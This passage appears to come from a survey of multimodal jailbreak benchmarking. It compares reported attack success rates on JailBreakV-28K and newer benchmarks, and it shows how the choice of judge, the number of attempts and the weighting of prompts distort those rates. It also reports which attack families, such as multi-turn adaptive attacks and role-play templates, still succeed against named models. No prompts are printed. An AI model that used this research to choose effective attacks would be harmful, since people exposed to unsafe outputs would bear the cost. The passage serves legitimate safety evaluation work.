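### Different meanings of attack success

These papers all report an attack success rate (ASR), but their figures can't be combined. Luo and colleagues used Llama Guard to judge the answers, while *E²AT* used a judge based on LLaVA. The results for VLMShield count inputs that pass a filter.

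Reported attack success rates (ASRs) on JailBreakV-28K can differ widely between papers. In comparing VLMShield with other defenses, Qi and colleagues tested SelfReminder, which adds instructions to the user's input reminding the model to behave safely. They report an ASR of 80.04% for LLaVA-1.5-13B with SelfReminder on the benchmark's image-based attacks. Luo and colleagues measured 11.6% for the same model with no defense. A safety reminder is very unlikely to have made the model seven times as vulnerable, so the two teams were probably counting different things as success.

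In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly by scoring eight attacks on three open models in three ways. Attacks translated into languages with little training data had an average ASR of 96.0% under keyword matching, which typically counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When the model Qwen3 judged the answers using a detailed scoring guide, the ASR was 2.7%. Garbled or irrelevant answers contain no refusal phrase, which may explain much of the gap.

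Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attack methods. In a separate experiment, they sampled 100 answers to each request without changing its wording, and the ASR reached 100% when judged by keyword matching and 50% when judged by Qwen3. They recommend that researchers define success explicitly, validate their judges, and give every attack the same number of attempts.

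## Newer models and newer benchmarks, 2025–2026

Papers that propose a defense usually first test the model without it. These baseline figures are the easiest way to see how newer models do on JailBreakV-28K.

### Newer models on JailBreakV-28K

*PRISM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared LLaVA-1.5, which Luo and colleagues had also tested, with Qwen2-VL, a newer Alibaba model. Chaowei Xiao co-wrote both papers. PRISM trains a model to work in four steps: examine the text of the request, describe the image in light of that text, reason about the two together, and then answer or refuse. The team fine-tuned models on about 6,000 worked examples, half of them harmless, then used preference training on 10,000 pairs of better and worse steps. GPT-4o scored the safety of each step separately, so a later mistake did not lower the score of a correct early step.

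The table gives ASRs with and without PRISM and two older defenses. VLGuard fine-tunes a model on examples of safe and unsafe images, and SPA-VL uses preference training. The last column gives a helpfulness score on ordinary tasks, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Defense | Text transfer attacks | Image-based attacks | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 65.61% | 22.85% | 13.1 |
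| LLaVA-1.5 | VLGuard | 48.82% | 0.03% | 12.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | SPA-VL | 5.64% | 2.36% | 20.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | PRISM | 2.85% | 0.50% | 20.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | None | 15.71% | 20.23% | 54.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | VLGuard | 1.68% | 0.00% | 17.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | SPA-VL | 1.95% | 5.08% | 46.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | PRISM | 1.46% | 0.07% | 48.9 |

Without a defense, text attacks succeeded about a quarter as often on Qwen2-VL as on LLaVA-1.5, while image-based attacks succeeded almost as often. This made image-based attacks the more successful kind on Qwen2-VL, which was not true of any of the ten models in 2024. Luo and colleagues had chosen text prompts that worked against the language models of that time, and later safety training may have taught models to refuse them.

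VLGuard's results on LLaVA-1.5 support Luo and colleagues' advice to defend against text as well as images. VLGuard stopped nearly all the image-based attacks, but almost half the text attacks still worked. On Qwen2-VL it stopped both kinds, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 54.4 to 17.7, so some of that safety probably came from refusing or barely answering ordinary requests. PRISM lowered the same model's score by only 5.5 points.

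A fairly low score on JailBreakV-28K is also weak evidence of how a model handles other kinds of attack. Without a defense, Qwen2-VL gave harmful answers to 78.02% of the harder questions in MIS, a test that requires reasoning about several images at once.

For a newer member of the Qwen family, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Awareness Injection*, report an average ASR of 18.81% on JailBreakV-28K's text transfer attacks. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, came out in late 2025. But this average gives equal weight to template, persuasion and logic prompts, and the three groups differ enormously in size. Nearly all the undefended persuasion rates in the paper are whole-number fractions of 342, and nearly all the logic rates are fractions of 74. That implies 342 persuasion prompts and 74 logic prompts among the benchmark's 5,000 texts, which leaves 4,584 templates. (The 2024 subtotals point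 to almost the same shares.) Weighting the results by these numbers changes them a great deal:

| Model, no defense | Template | Persuasion | Logic | Reported average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 18.8% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 39.5% | 7.4% | 10.8% | 19.2% | 36.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 81.6% | 16.2% | 49.7% | 49.2% | 76.7% |

Qwen3-VL looks slightly safer than DeepSeek-VL, an older model, by the reported average. By the weighted one it is 12 points worse.

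The choice of image mattered more here than in 2024, at least for some models. DeepSeek-VL's ASR on template prompts was 24.2% with random noise and 48.7% with a generated picture, while LLaVA-1.6's varied by less than two percentage points. Luo and colleagues found that the image barely matters, but they averaged over ten models, which can hide a large effect on a model like DeepSeek-VL.

The paper's own defense finds the parts of the model's image representation that are closest to a list of unsafe words and moves them even closer. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that models fail to detect danger in pictures because the warning signal is too weak. That can't be the whole explanation, because the defense also cut Qwen3-VL's ASR from 48.3% to 8.2% on template prompts with a blank image, which contains no danger to detect. Moving any image's representation closer to unsafe words may simply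 make the model more likely to treat the text as unsafe.

The paper's comparison with rival defenses is not reliable. On MM-SafetyBench, the ASRs under four competing defenses are about 0.90, 0.92, 0.45 and 0.30 times the undefended rates, across attacks and for all three models in the table above. Separate experiments would almost never produce such a regular pattern. The undefended JailBreakV-28K rates look more trustworthy, since they mostly correspond to whole numbers of prompts.

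### Why scores from different papers don't line up

Text attacks succeeded 48.5% of the time on Qwen3-VL in one paper and 15.7% of the time on the older Qwen2-VL in the other. The gap probably doesn't reflect a real decline in safety. When Li and colleagues tested three generations on the harder MIS questions, the ASR fell from 78.02% for Qwen2-VL to 64.16% for Qwen2.5-VL and 12.78% for Qwen3-VL. It is more likely that the two papers judged success differently, although Qwen3-VL could also be unusually weak against templates.

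Using a subset of the benchmark seems to have mattered less here. On a small version of JailBreakV-28K, Qwen2-VL's ASR was 14.36% for text attacks and 22.36% for image-based ones, both within about two points of the full results. VLSBench, also using a small subset, reports a safety rate of 84.28% for Qwen2-VL-7B, which implies a similar jailbreak ASR of 15.72%.

Teams that try to follow the same procedure can still get different results. Li and colleagues say they kept the benchmark's original evaluation settings. Their text result for LLaVA-1.5 is close to the 61.4% and 65.6% that Luo and colleagues reported for the model's two sizes, but their image-based result, 22.85%, is about twice the original 10.4% and 11.6%.

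Judges differ in which attacks they score more leniently, so scaling all the scores up or down cannot correct for the choice of judge. Nguyen and colleagues compared two judges on DeepInception, an attack that uses layers of fiction. A fine-tuned classifier counted none of the answers as successes, while a judge based on Qwen3 counted 37.3%. The classifier was more lenient than the Qwen3 judge on requests in languages with little training data. The team read the 50 answers selected for Vicuna on those requests and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

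The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% after 90 attempts, though the attack itself is no better. On JailBreakV-28K, counting a text as successful if any of its four versions worked would give a higher attack success rate from the same answers.

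Some newer work guards against these problems. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) combines several judging methods by vote. It also excludes from its test data every image version of any text used to build the defense, which VLMShield's random split did not do.

### Do known attacks still work?

JailBreakV-28K scores are much harder to find for the leading commercial models than for small open ones. The evidence on whether the benchmark's attacks would still work on those commercial models is mostly indirect and comes from text-only tests.

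*JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published text attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models. Attack success rates (ASRs) were generally lower on newer models, especially within the same family, and some attacks did much worse than their inventors reported. Small models sometimes had lower ASRs than large ones because they couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak and gave irrelevant or incoherent answers. Some low scores on any jailbreak benchmark may therefore reflect a lack of ability.

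*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tried 30 attacks on 100 harmful requests. Fixed templates had limited success, but attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation kept working. GPT-5.2 resisted all 30 attacks on only 6% of the requests, Gemini 3 Pro on 2%, and Qwen3-VL on none. These figures may be too low, because the team used each attack's original judge, and some of those judges only look for refusal phrases. Still, a model could do well on JailBreakV-28K, where more than 90% of text prompts are templates, and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt after a refusal.

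The October 2026 benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, also measures what JailBreakV-28K leaves out: how a model answers the same requests without a jailbreak. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside known single-turn attacks. They define the resilience gap as

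resilience gap = safety rate without attack − safety rate under attack.

Under attack, the overall share of unsafe answers rose 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The average rise was about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons for this. The models may have recognized the jailbreak and refused because of its wording, they may have failed to understand the altered request, or the judge may have misread the answers. The results don't show which is right. If models do learn to recognize known jailbreaks, they are especially likely to recognize those in JailBreakV-28K, because its prompts have been public since 2024 and researchers already train defenses on them. MLCommons keeps its own prompts secret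 partly for this reason.

Role-play and template attacks still had the highest unsafe-answer rate of any category in the MLCommons test, at 35.7%, while attacks that encode or slightly alter the request stayed below 15%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the weaker results for templates on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, because MLCommons included much smaller models and left out multi-turn attacks, which were the strongest in the other test.

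The exact percentages are uncertain because the MLCommons judge makes many mistakes. On a human-labelled sample, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. As with Llama Guard in 2024, those error rates can't apply unchanged to the full test, where the judge marked only 18.65% of the answers under attack as unsafe. Judging errors could account for part of the fall in unsafe answers for the three larger models.

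### A wider benchmark with three scores

In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) criticize JailBreakV-28K and similar datasets mainly for being too narrow. By their count, JailBreakV-28K has 16 risk categories, one type of prompt, five attack methods, no defenses and one measure (attack success rate). Their own benchmark has 50 categories, 13 attacks, 15 defenses and three types of prompt (requests for advice, instructions and statements).

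OmniSafeBench-MM replaces the single success rate with three scores:

- Harmfulness runs from minor harm to one person up to catastrophic harm to society.
- Intent alignment measures whether the answer does what the request asked for.
- Level of detail measures how specific the answer is.

An answer that only translates a harmful request would score low on intent alignment, and a vague answer about a dangerous subject would score low on detail. An ASR counts each as either a success or a failure. Jia and colleagues also want to find rare answers that could do great harm, which an average over thousands of answers can hide.

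Their criticisms of JailBreakV-28K's coverage are fair, but including more categories and attacks doesn't make a measurement more accurate. OmniSafeBench-MM may also have visual leakage. For its basic image-text pairs, GPT-4o wrote a harmful request, another step extracted the dangerous words, and an image generator drew "a photo of" them. The text therefore reveals the harm before any attack alters it. Work on "visual exclusivity" makes the related objection that JailBreakV-28K tests whether text attacks transfer, rather than testing harm that depends on understanding an image.

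### Separating the causes of a jailbreak

Wang and colleagues, in MMJailBench, object that existing benchmarks use fixed pairs of prompts and images. When such a pair succeeds, its topic, its wording and its image could each be responsible. Their solution is to combine every option with every other:

272 harmful requests × 6 framings × 5 image contexts × 2 carriers = 16,320 inputs.

The framings include a story, an academic analysis and a piece of code. The carrier is the form the instruction takes, either ordinary text or text inside an image.

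The objection is only partly right about JailBreakV-28K, which does pair the same text with four different images. Its requests and jailbreaks are harder to separate, because selecting the strongest prompts left different requests with different sets of jailbreaks. MMJailBench also used JailBreakV-28K as a source for its list of harmful topics.

Across 16 models, average ASRs ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.96% and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 30.50%. GPT-5 was also the judge, so its own ASR may be somewhat too low. Models from the same family could differ widely. Qwen3-VL-8B had an ASR of 19.84%, while the commercial Qwen3-VL-Plus had 62.02%.

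Wang and colleagues base their finding that wording matters most on a gap of more than 40 percentage points between the most and least successful framings. But by the paper's own measure, the range between the highest and lowest ASR, the choice of harmful request mattered more than framing in 14 of the 16 models. That comparison is not quite fair either, because chance alone would produce a wider range among 272 requests with 60 answers each per model than among six framings with 2,720 each. The safer conclusion is that framing matters more than the image context.

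The image results help explain why Luo and colleagues saw so little effect from images. Without an image, the average attack success rate was 34.77%. Adding a nature photograph, random noise or a blank image raised it by 0.7 to 2.2 points. These resemble three of the four image types in JailBreakV-28K. Images related to the request raised it by 8 to 13 points. Their conclusion is therefore roughly right for irrelevant images, except with DeepSeek-VL, but not for relevant ones.

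MMJailBench also provides a fairer comparison of text and images than the one from 2024, since it puts the same instructions in both forms and doesn't select either for success. Instructions in ordinary text succeeded 50.70% of the time and instructions inside images 40.59%. Some of that difference could come from models misreading the image, so Wang and colleagues also calculated a conditional rate:

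conditional ASR = successes / (all inputs − inputs the model misunderstood).

This gives 50.89% for text and 42.34% for images. Text still leads by less than nine points, compared with 43 points between the text transfer and image-based attacks of 2024. Much of that older gap probably came from filtering only the text prompts for success. The effect of the carrier also varies between models, from 0.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 50.5 for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.
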